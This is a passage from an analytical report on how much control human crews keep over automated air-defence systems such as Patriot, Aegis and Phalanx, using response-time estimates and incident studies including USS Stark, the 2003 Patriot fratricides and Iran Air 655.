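The team based these levels on its own risk ratings, not on trials with crews, and they suit threats that allow several minutes. The team also modelled full automation of all 17 steps for a hypersonic missile that a ship's radar detects 90 seconds before impact. Dividing that time equally gives each step about 5.3 seconds.

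### How many seconds are left for a person?

Three simplified examples show how much time a crew might have against a single target. Each allows the machine ten seconds to confirm the track, aim and launch, and leaves the remaining time for a person.

A ballistic missile follows nearly the same path as a thrown stone. Without air resistance, one that leaves the ground at 45 degrees and lands at a distance R stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile with a range of 300 kilometres would fly for about 247 seconds and land at about 1,700 metres a second. Jones and colleagues list a range of 100 kilometres for Patriot's radar, which would detect this missile about 67 seconds before impact. They give its interceptor a range of 20 kilometres and a speed of about 1,400 metres a second. To hit the missile at that range, the interceptor must fly for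 14 seconds and arrive 12 seconds before the missile would land, so it must launch about 26 seconds before impact. After the machine's ten seconds, about 30 seconds remain before that launch.

A sea-skimming cruise missile is much slower, but the curve of the Earth hides it for most of its flight. A radar at height h₁ can see an object at height h₂ from a distance of roughly

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

with the heights in metres and the distance in kilometres. A radar 16 metres above the water would therefore first see a missile flying at 4 metres when it was about 25 kilometres away. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives Houthi cruise missiles a speed of around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or 306 metres a second, which leaves 81 seconds before impact.

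The crew can't use all of that time. US destroyers in the Red Sea had usually shot down such missiles at eight miles or more, according to Style Magazine's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. To do the same with an interceptor flying at 1,200 metres a second, a ship would have to launch within 28 seconds of detection, which leaves 18 seconds for a person.

A mortar shell that lands five kilometres away flies for about 32 seconds, calculated with the same formula as for the ballistic missile. A nearby radar might detect it almost at once, but a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres can hit it only in the last eight seconds and must be ready to fire when they begin. Before then, the crew has about 14 seconds to decide.

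| Threat | Speed | Distance when detected | Time to impact | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile with a 300 km range | 1,700 m/s at impact | 100 km | 67 s | About 30 s |
| Sea-skimming cruise missile | 306 m/s | 25 km | 81 s | About 18 s |
| Mortar shell fired from 5 km | 220 m/s at impact | 5 km | 32 s | About 14 s |

An alert operator who was already watching the screen could probably make one decision within these times. Drivers in the video study needed 7 to 20 seconds just to work out where the other cars were.

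Small changes in the threat can use up all the time available to respond. Jones and colleagues list a Russian anti-ship missile, the Moskit, that flies at about 1,000 metres a second. The same ship would detect it 24 seconds before impact and would have less than one second before it had to launch an interceptor to hit the missile eight miles away. It would therefore have to intercept the missile at closer range, which is riskier. A rocket fired on a flat path from three kilometres away at 350 metres a second would arrive in under nine seconds, before the machine's ten seconds were up.

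### What crews set and what they can stop

Patriot's semi-automatic mode needs the crew's approval to fire, while its automatic mode fires unless the crew vetoes it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the crew can abort an interceptor in flight in either mode.

A systems engineer at the main contractor told him that the firing logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when its users would have accepted almost any risk of a mistake. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

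That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too fast for people to control directly. The 30 seconds in the example might be enough time to approve or refuse, but not to check each step. He objects that the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the computer. He thinks the Army came out of that war trusting the mode too much. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

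**Aegis**, the combat system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers, gives crews finer control. They enter "doctrine statements" that define what the computer will do automatically with tracks that meet certain conditions. For example, a crew could allow automatic firing only at fast, low tracks approaching from one direction, and make all other firing decisions themselves. According to a Navy training slide, *Weapon Posture 1*, the ship's command has discretion over automatic tracking and engagement.

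What happens when an Aegis crew does nothing therefore depends on which statements are active. This avoids Patriot's all-or-nothing choice, but narrow conditions can delay the response to a real missile until the crew approves it, and broad ones can cover a friendly aircraft.

**Phalanx** is a gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. It has its own radar and can search, track and fire without the rest of the ship's combat system. A Navy training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, lists an automatic and a manual mode for air targets. In manual mode, a person has to order the gun to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at objects whose speed and course fall within preset limits unless the crew orders it to hold fire. Phalanx doesn't use identification friend or foe (IFF), so the crew needs to know that no friendly aircraft is nearby before switching to automatic.

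There is little time for human approval at this range. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, give a response time of five to six seconds for Goalkeeper, a similar Dutch gun. If an operator took another five seconds to approve, a missile flying at 306 metres a second would come 1.5 kilometres closer, which is most of the gun's useful range. The catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, so real response times may be longer.

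**C-RAM**, the US Army's defence against rockets, artillery and mortars, includes a land-based version of Phalanx and a separate function that warns soldiers to take cover. The Army fielded both between 2005 and early 2007, according to its handbook *Weapon Systems 2011* (2011). Soldiers lose only a few minutes to a false warning, so the alarm can safely sound without anyone's approval.

The gun is more dangerous because helicopters and other friendly aircraft often fly near the bases it protects. Public descriptions generally say that an operator checks that the airspace is clear before letting it fire, though procedures may differ between bases. Army Technology's *C-RAM system* describes a training exercise in which the gun stopped its target with a four-second burst, which would be 300 shells at the ship version's maximum rate of 4,500 rounds a minute. The land version's shells explode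 by themselves if they miss, so fewer come down intact on the people below.

**Iron Dome**, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land. The crew or its commanders mark the areas to protect beforehand, and the system ignores rockets heading for open ground. This saves interceptors and leaves people with fewer decisions to make. Public accounts usually describe an operator who authorises the launch, but some describe fully automatic operation, and Israel has not published enough detail to show which is correct. Residents of Sderot, a town close to Gaza, get about 15 seconds of warning to reach a shelter, so an operator would have very little time to decide there.

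| System | What people set beforehand | What the crew can stop | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Identification method, firing mode | A launch, or an interceptor in flight | It doesn't fire |
| Patriot, automatic | Identification method, firing mode | An engagement, or an interceptor in flight | It fires |
| Aegis | Conditions for automatic action | An engagement | It depends on the active conditions |
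| Phalanx, manual | Mode, limits on target speed and course | Firing | It doesn't fire |
| Phalanx, automatic | Mode, limits on target speed and course | Firing | It fires |
| C-RAM | Where and when the gun may fire | Firing | It doesn't fire if the unit requires approval |
| Iron Dome | Areas to protect | A launch | Public accounts differ |

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that crews often have only nominal control over air-defence systems. They examined 28 systems and concluded that speed, complexity and the demands on operators had reduced people to "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They consider control at the moment of use decisive, and don't accept design and development decisions as a substitute.

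Their objection is strongest for a system like Patriot in automatic mode, where the target could be an aircraft with people on board and the crew has only seconds to notice a mistake. It is weaker for a gun that fires at mortar shells, since very little else moves like a mortar shell. The important human decision there is whether to switch the gun on while friendly aircraft are nearby, and the crew usually has time to make it properly.

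### When twenty missiles arrive together

If a crew must approve each shot, an attacker can defeat it by sending more targets than it can handle, which is known as a saturation attack. Suppose an operator needs seven seconds for each decision and has 18 seconds before it is too late to launch, as in the cruise missile example. If 20 missiles appear at once, the operator can approve two interceptions in time. The other 18 missiles get past the outer defence, even if every decision is correct.

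Spacing the missiles out helps less than one might expect. If one appears every five seconds, the operator falls two seconds further behind with each decision. The nth missile gets its answer after

7 + 2(n − 1) seconds

which passes 18 seconds at the seventh missile. From then on, an operator who skips the hopeless cases can deal with at most five missiles in every seven. A second operator would solve the problem in this example, provided that the two could divide up the targets without confusion. Against 20 missiles at once, the ship would need ten operators.

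Computers can keep up with far more targets than a crew can. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the Aegis radar can track more than 100. Watts and Bode report that Goalkeeper can track up to 30 and prioritise up to four for engagement at the same time. Machines can also reach the limits of their capacity, and launchers can run out of missiles. A Patriot battalion has at most 192 missiles ready to fire, and often fires two at one target.

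A crew that expects a saturation attack therefore has to approve targets in groups or switch to a mode that doesn't need its approval. In veto mode, the operator in the example could examine only two of the 20 tracks in time, and the system would fire at the other 18 whether or not they were hostile. The crew has more control if it limits automatic fire before the attack, for example by allowing it only in a sector kept clear of friendly aircraft.

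By early 2024, US destroyers in the Red Sea had faced only a mild version of this problem. Navy Times reported that most interceptions had involved one or two targets at a time. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told the paper it was not yet clear how crews and systems would handle coordinated salvos. Some attacks were larger, and on 9 January the British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down seven drones, according to The Maritime Executive.

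### USS Stark, 1987: a gun on stand-by

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21 (Crane, 2019, *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*). Iraq was at war with Iran but on fairly good terms with the United States, and its aircraft often flew past American ships on their way to attack other ships.

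Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's investigation. Most of the chronology is legible in the copy the U.S. Navy (2018) released, but censors blacked out his opinions about the causes.

The crew had plenty of warning about the aircraft. An American radar plane had been reporting it for about an hour, and the captain had told the officer in charge of the ship's defence to watch it closely.

| Time | Event |
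|---|---|
| 20:50 | The technician who operates the Phalanx leaves the control room to go to the toilet |
| 20:58 | The ship's own radar detects the fighter |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to send a standard radio warning, and the officer in charge replies, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The fighter turns towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 21:07 | The fighter launches its first missile |
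| 21:08 | The crew sends its first radio warning, and the fighter launches its second missile |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit |

The crew had much less warning about the missiles. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the fighter launched the first one from 22.5 nautical miles, a distance that an Exocet covers in about two and a quarter minutes. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the pilot fired the second 70 seconds later, but that it struck 25 seconds after the first. The second missile had less distance to cover because the fighter had flown closer.

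The Phalanx stayed on stand-by throughout the attack, and the crew fired no weapons. But a few days later the captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew had been switching the gun from manual to automatic mode. The investigators' finding that it stayed on stand-by is more reliable, because they had more time and cross-examined the people in the control room.

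The Naval Institute judged that the gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship side-on. This is far from certain, because the missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the area the gun could cover, and nothing indicates that it detected them. The gun had also failed one of its tests intermittently, and the crew hadn't fired it since 22 March.

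The released findings don't suggest that the ship was lost to a slow approval, since they record no request to fire and no order to engage the aircraft. The criticisms the Naval Institute quotes from a public version of the investigation concern the captain's leadership and the crew's readiness for air attack. In automatic mode, the gun would have needed no approval to fire, but somebody had to select that mode, and the crew didn't recognise the danger in time.

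The need for approval did delay the radio warning by about five minutes, and an earlier call might have made a difference. Three days before, an Iraqi fighter had approached the destroyer Coontz. The crew asked it to identify itself when it was 39 miles away, turned the ship side-on and loaded a missile onto the launcher. That pilot never turned towards the ship, although he may not have intended to attack anyway.

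Too many false alarms may also have contributed. The sailor who monitored the ship's electronic warning equipment had switched off its audible missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him, and he saw no missile warning on his screen. Lookouts spotted the first missile, but their shout of "missile inbound" reached the bridge and not the officer who could have ordered the ship's defence.

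### USS Gravely, 2024, and the attacks since

In January 2024, USS Gravely's Phalanx gun destroyed a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship, closer than any earlier missile had come to an American warship in the Red Sea. U.S. Central Command (2024) announced that the ship had shot down the missile without damage or injuries, but did not mention the Phalanx or the distance. A senior defence official later confirmed both to Navy Times. Lendon reported that no US ship had used the gun in that conflict before.

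Longer-range interceptors should normally have engaged the missile first, and the Navy hasn't explained why they didn't stop it. Van Tol suggested that the missile may have flown so low that the ship detected it late, or that Gravely may have fired other weapons and missed. Slow human approval could also be the reason, but no public evidence supports this. The official denied that the missile was more sophisticated than earlier ones.

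The Navy also hasn't said which mode the gun was in. It was probably in automatic mode, given how few seconds remained. Luck may also have helped. According to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, Gravely carries only one Phalanx, towards the rear of the ship. A missile from dead ahead might have been outside the gun's field of view, as the Exocets may have been for Stark's gun.

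Armed forces seldom reveal which modes their crews use in combat, so the larger missile and drone attacks of 2025 and 2026 have added little public evidence. The best-known American case is the defence of Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar, against Iranian ballistic missiles in June 2025. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Patriot crews had known they would have about two minutes to succeed or fail. That is longer than the 67 seconds in the example above, but the crews had to deal with several missiles in that time. Caine didn't say whether they had approved each launch or had let the system fire automatically.

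## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down allied aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases, the crew's screen showed the aircraft as a missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. All three incidents were fratricide, the military term for firing on one's own or allied forces. According to UPI (2003), US Central Command reported that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, so every aircraft a Patriot crew might have shot at was friendly.

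| | RAF Tornado | US Air Force F-16 | US Navy F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in Iraq | 23 March | 24 March | 2 April |
| What the screen showed | An anti-radiation missile | Not public | A ballistic missile |
| Firing mode | Not stated publicly | Automatic, by one press account | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
| Time to decide | About a minute, by the British inquiry | Unknown | Seconds |
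| Deaths | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### The Tornado and the missing reply

At 2:48 in the morning, the Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent from almost 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew near the border was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew launched an interceptor, which killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

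The RAF's board of inquiry traced the misidentification to the rules in Patriot's computer, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The computer's criteria for identifying hostile missiles included their flight path and failure to answer IFF (identification friend or foe) signals. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

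A reply from the aircraft would have prevented the error. Ground staff had checked its encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that didn't trigger the cockpit warning. Pilots had a procedure for flying without IFF, but this crew didn't know they needed it.

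Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the Patriot battery hadn't loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor. It may have mattered less than the Mode 4 failure, since a power failure in the aircraft's equipment could have stopped it from sending either code.

The Patriot crew was also poorly connected to other units. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before.

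Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The board says about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says less than ten seconds. The board's figure deserves more weight because its members had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses in both countries, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing. The two figures may also measure different intervals, such as the time since the track appeared and the time since the computer labelled it a missile.

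In either case, the crew faced a deadline only because the system had mislabelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. A real missile would have destroyed the radar if the crew had waited too long, but the Tornado was on its way to land. The board thought that with more time, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the crew couldn't know this. Such an error is especially hard to correct because it also makes people believe they have no time to check it.

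It is still unclear how far the shot was the crew's own decision, though the accounts suggest that someone chose to fire. The board writes that the crew launched the missile and had time "to decide whether to engage". US Central Command found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A British defence source quoted by The Times blamed "human intervention and technical failure".

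But none of these accounts includes the firing mode. Hawley says that after the Tornado incident, commanders looked for a way to stay in automatic mode without firing immediately, which suggests that automatic mode was already common. If this battery was using it, the crew would have been deciding whether to stop a launch, and "the crew launched" would mean that they didn't stop it. The British wording fits a deliberate launch better, but it isn't conclusive.

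### The F-16 that fired back

The next day, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an F-16. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, according to AP. Nobody was hurt, because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, an official said in AFP's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

*Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the Patriot had "prepared to fire". UPI, citing the same newspaper, says the crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode. If so, nobody was there to veto a launch, and the system was fully automatic in practice. But the public evidence doesn't show what was on the screen, or that a launch was imminent. Patriot batteries often locked their radars on to friendly aircraft without firing.

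Patriot's errors also made allied pilots more likely to fire on their own side. Many considered Patriot more dangerous than any of Iraq's air-defence missiles, according to a history by Benjamin Lambeth quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army*. When a Patriot locked onto them, some dropped chaff, strips that confuse radar, and called controllers to get the lock released. The Air Force said the F-16 pilot who hit a Patriot radar hadn't known it was American, but another F-16 pilot said afterwards that there was now one radar fewer to target them.

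### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. According to Hawley, Patriot could launch only if the computer had classified a track as a threat, the system was in automatic mode, and the launcher was in ready status, so a launcher on standby could not fire.

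This amounted to an improvised approval mode, since nothing could fire until a person brought a launcher to ready. Its weakness was that the order to do so, which normally means only "prepare to fire", would also cause the launcher to fire at whatever the computer had already classified as a threat.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and his squadron commander were flying two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. One Patriot battery reported White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's control centre marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the fighting also reported detecting a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to the Central Command summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made everyone more confident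 that the aircraft was a missile.

Soldiers in the second battery, Echo, had reason to believe their screen. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) draws on sources in the battalion and on the weeks he spent embedded with it as a television reporter. He says the display showed a launch point in Iraq, an impact point on Echo's position, and tracking by several batteries. Echo's soldiers had seen many false missile tracks, but none that looked like this.

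The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. They used the same kind of radar and software and shared their tracks, so a single fault could cause errors in both, just as one unsuitable setting can cause errors in several protection relays.

The battalion's tactical director then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Ready launchers were the only condition still missing for automatic fire, so the system fired once the order was carried out.

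Central Command's summary, by contrast, says the control centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In that version people approved a shot at the wrong target, while in Hawley's nobody had yet meant to shoot. Hawley's version is more convincing, because he examined the incident for the Army and Riggs's sources had already described an automatic launch set off by an order to bring the launchers up. But nobody can replay the engagement, because the battalion's data recorders weren't working.

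An operator might have caught the mistake by pressing one tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked. Crews can also destroy an interceptor in flight, but UPI reports that White radioed that he saw two missiles launch, and six seconds later he was dead. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered that hindsight. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

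Investigators also differ on what the radar detected. According to Central Command's summary, operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says the crew fired at a false missile track, which was later attributed to electromagnetic interference. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. In Hawley's account, the seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's aircraft. If he is right, a working IFF transponder might not have saved White, because the crew was not looking at his aircraft's track.

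Another battery in the same battalion saw the same kind of false missile that night, but it had more time and didn't fire. Alpha Battery was about 100 miles further south when its screen changed the second F/A-18 from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. According to Riggs, its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data. This is only one case and depends on unnamed sources, but it is probably the closest thing in the public record to a direct comparison between crews with more and less time to check.

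The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the control centre and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. That was probably the right decision, since Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. But false alarms could also have led a crew to ignore a real attack.

The battalion had seen the problem before the war. Riggs was in its operations centre in Kuwait when a missile symbol appeared and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report said a battery in Jordan had also had false missile tracks before the invasion, but that nobody had told Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's training simulator couldn't reproduce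 the false tracks, so crews couldn't practise recognising them.

### Rare errors, but a large share of the shots

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30-day main campaign, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 flights. US Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two allied aircraft, so 18 percent of their targets were friendly.

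These figures differ so much because friendly aircraft were far more common than missiles. The share of engagements that are wrong is

wrong share = Fe/(Fe + Mh)

where F is the number of friendly flights, e is the chance of shooting one down, M is the number of enemy missiles that need engaging, and h is the share of them that the system engages. With F = 41,000, e = 1/20,500, M = 9 and h = 1, there are two wrong engagements for every nine right ones, which gives 2/11.

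If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas instead of nine and everything else had stayed the same, the two shootdowns would have been about 0.2 percent of engagements, and the same error rate would have looked very low. With only nine missiles, Patriot could have shot down no more than one friendly flight in about 450,000 to keep the share to 1 percent, an error rate 22 times lower.

Two shootdowns are too few to measure the rate well. If they were independent random events, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about one in 5,700 flights to one in 170,000. A flight could pass several Patriot units, each of which might misread it. About 60 units were in the field, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate per observation could lead to deaths.

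The computer's labels were probably much less reliable than the number of shootdowns suggests. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, while Central Command counted 14 Iraqi missiles fired at Kuwait. If there were 200 false tracks, about 93 percent of the missile symbols on Patriot screens would have been wrong. Some false tracks may have disappeared before anyone could fire, but cases like Alpha Battery's show that people stopped at least some launches the system would have made.

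Patriot performed much better against real missiles. Its crews engaged all nine that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes confirmed by other sensors and one probable success. None of the missiles hurt anyone in the coalition or damaged anything. According to Hawley and colleagues, crews made these interceptions by running the system in automatic mode and monitoring it.

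This evidence is stronger than the claims made after the 1991 Gulf War. According to UPI, the Pentagon first said Patriot had shot down 41 of the 42 Scuds it targeted, but congressional auditors later put the rate closer to 9 percent. The missiles of 2003 were easier to hit because they were relatively slow and didn't break up in flight. But crews had little time, because the missiles had a short range and the coalition wanted to destroy them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

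A slower system might have saved the three airmen but let some of those missiles through. Riggs heard Army commanders say that one early interception, on 20 March, protected a base with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. More than three people could easily have died without it, though the exact number is impossible to know.

### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls: unreliable IFF, poor sharing of information between units, and an operating philosophy that didn't suit the war.

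Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) performed very poorly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, since training exercises had shown the same weakness. In a 1988 exercise that UPI describes, Patriot crews "fired on" half of the friendly aircraft that strayed into their zones while jamming blocked radio and IFF. When IFF worked again, the rate fell to 6 percent. A further safeguard was still needed, and the Defense Science Board suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. The RAF's board found that the planners of the Tornado's route hadn't taken account of where the Patriot batteries were or what they could reach.

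Poor information sharing could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone" on the battlefield, in the Defense Science Board's words. The Tornado case fits this description well, but the F/A-18 case fits less well because the batteries did share information and reinforced each other's mistake. More communication helps mainly when it brings in independent knowledge, such as a flight controller's report that two F/A-18s are on their way home. Such knowledge could be hard to get, since White expected to switch controllers and radio frequencies 12 times on the way to his target.

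Patriot batteries were meant to operate largely automatically, and operators were trained to trust the software. This made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

John Hawley led an Army study of how the crews had come to rely so heavily on the computer. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, and tests before 2003 had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Developers hoped that better technology would solve this, and assumed that operators would catch the errors in the meantime, though nobody tested whether they could. According to Hawley, the test results didn't reach training courses or battle procedures, and crews learned to react quickly, engage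 early and trust the system without question. The RAF's board describes the training in almost the same terms.

The Army's own inquiry criticised crews' training for practising "rote drills" instead of judgement, and called Patriot "too lethal" for people with such limited training. Hawley recalls that the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991, on the assumption that automation required less skill. He thinks it requires more, because the operator no longer handles routine engagements and has to recognise the rare ones in which the computer is wrong.

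Crews also had trouble staying alert. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even with somebody at the controls.

Hawley had reason to favour this conclusion, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the test results and the British inquiry support him. His explanation fits the Tornado case best, since that crew apparently had about a minute and lacked the training to use it well. It explains less of the F/A-18 case, where a better-trained director might have remembered the firing mode, although the same order still meant different things depending on that mode.

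### Waiting for the Air Force

After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, prohibited the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Trench Art adds that commanders barred crews from using fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF.

Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, and that the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". In the earlier example of a missile with a range of 300 kilometres, people had about 30 seconds to decide. If the battery, its battalion and the Air Force controller each took ten seconds to understand and pass on the request, no time would be left to send back an answer. The coalition never found out what harm this would do, because no more ballistic missiles needed intercepting.

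Delay does much less harm against aircraft than against ballistic missiles. UPI describes a simulation, presented in 1995, in which friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds and hostile ones for at least 90. When crews waited 60 seconds before firing, fratricide fell by 86 percent and the number of hostile aircraft getting through did not rise. Real enemies might not follow this pattern, particularly if they learned the rule. Still, the result suggests requiring permission to fire at aircraft and allowing faster action against ballistic missiles.

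Such a rule depends on the label that was wrong in 2003. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, and its crews fired at the Tornado and the F/A-18 because their screens showed missiles. A rule that required permission only for tracks labelled as aircraft would have protected neither. The rule would need a separate check, such as one on the target's speed, before the system could treat a track as a ballistic missile. A speed check would have been less useful for the Tornado, since some missiles fly at speeds closer to an aircraft's.

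### What changed and what didn't

*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes how the Army replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. It had the same effect as putting launchers on standby, but operators had to consent explicitly to engaging a track. This is a proper approval mode because operators approve a particular target, and an order to prepare can't accidentally count as consent. However, it also brings back the delay that automatic mode was meant to avoid.

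The Army also came to accept that the computer could be wrong. It added oversight to the chain of people who make firing decisions, and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors taught trainees to question and check the system's labels. The Army also tested a larger control centre at battalion level, like the one on an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage an engagement. The British changed their aircraft too. The RAF inquiry's reviewing officer recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

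These changes didn't solve the problem. Hawley wrote that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in an operational test of new Patriot software a few years after the war. He found that the test crews' training had again focused on completing events instead of building skill. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing, later reported that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

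Much of this was still true in 2017, when Hawley wrote that the Army hadn't substantially lengthened the training and still moved people out of crew jobs before they became proficient. Crews therefore weren't fully prepared to supervise an automatic system, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force also still held the authority to fire, and getting its permission could take too long to stop the missiles Patriot was built to intercept.

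Evidence since then is limited. Trench Art mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot shot down a Ukrainian F-16 in August 2024. Friendly fire also brought down American aircraft in 2026, but the suspected or confirmed cause was other aircraft, not Patriot batteries. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* (Air Data News) covers the March losses, and *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) covers a loss in December.

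One way around the permission problem is to grant permission to fire before any missile is in the air. Commanders could have done this when defending Al Udeid air base in June 2025. According to General Caine's account in TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*, the crews heard growing talk of an attack during the day, and towards sunset headquarters ordered them to point their launchers north. Whether commanders gave permission in advance isn't public.

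## Do crews who make the firing decision themselves avoid such errors?

Crews who made the firing decision themselves have also shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, and in two cases they killed everyone on board an airliner. Patriot's computer mislabelled aircraft before the 2003 shootdowns, but leaving such decisions to people would not necessarily prevent similar errors.

### Iran Air 655, 1988: accurate data and a wrong belief

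On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had recorded its radar data and many of the operators' button presses. Investigators checked the crew's memories against these recordings and reported the differences in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

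Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 10:13 local time. Four minutes later, the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a civilian and military airfield. About three minutes after take-off, the sailor responsible for identification reported an IFF code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

The airliner never sent that code. The sailor had selected its track as it left the airport, but his IFF equipment kept monitoring the area around the airport until somebody changed the setting by hand. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, since atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

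From then on, most of the crew believed they were watching an F-14. Only one officer questioned this, jumping up to say the plane might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to show he had heard.

| | What the recordings show | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Only the code that air traffic control had assigned | A code used by Iranian F-14s |
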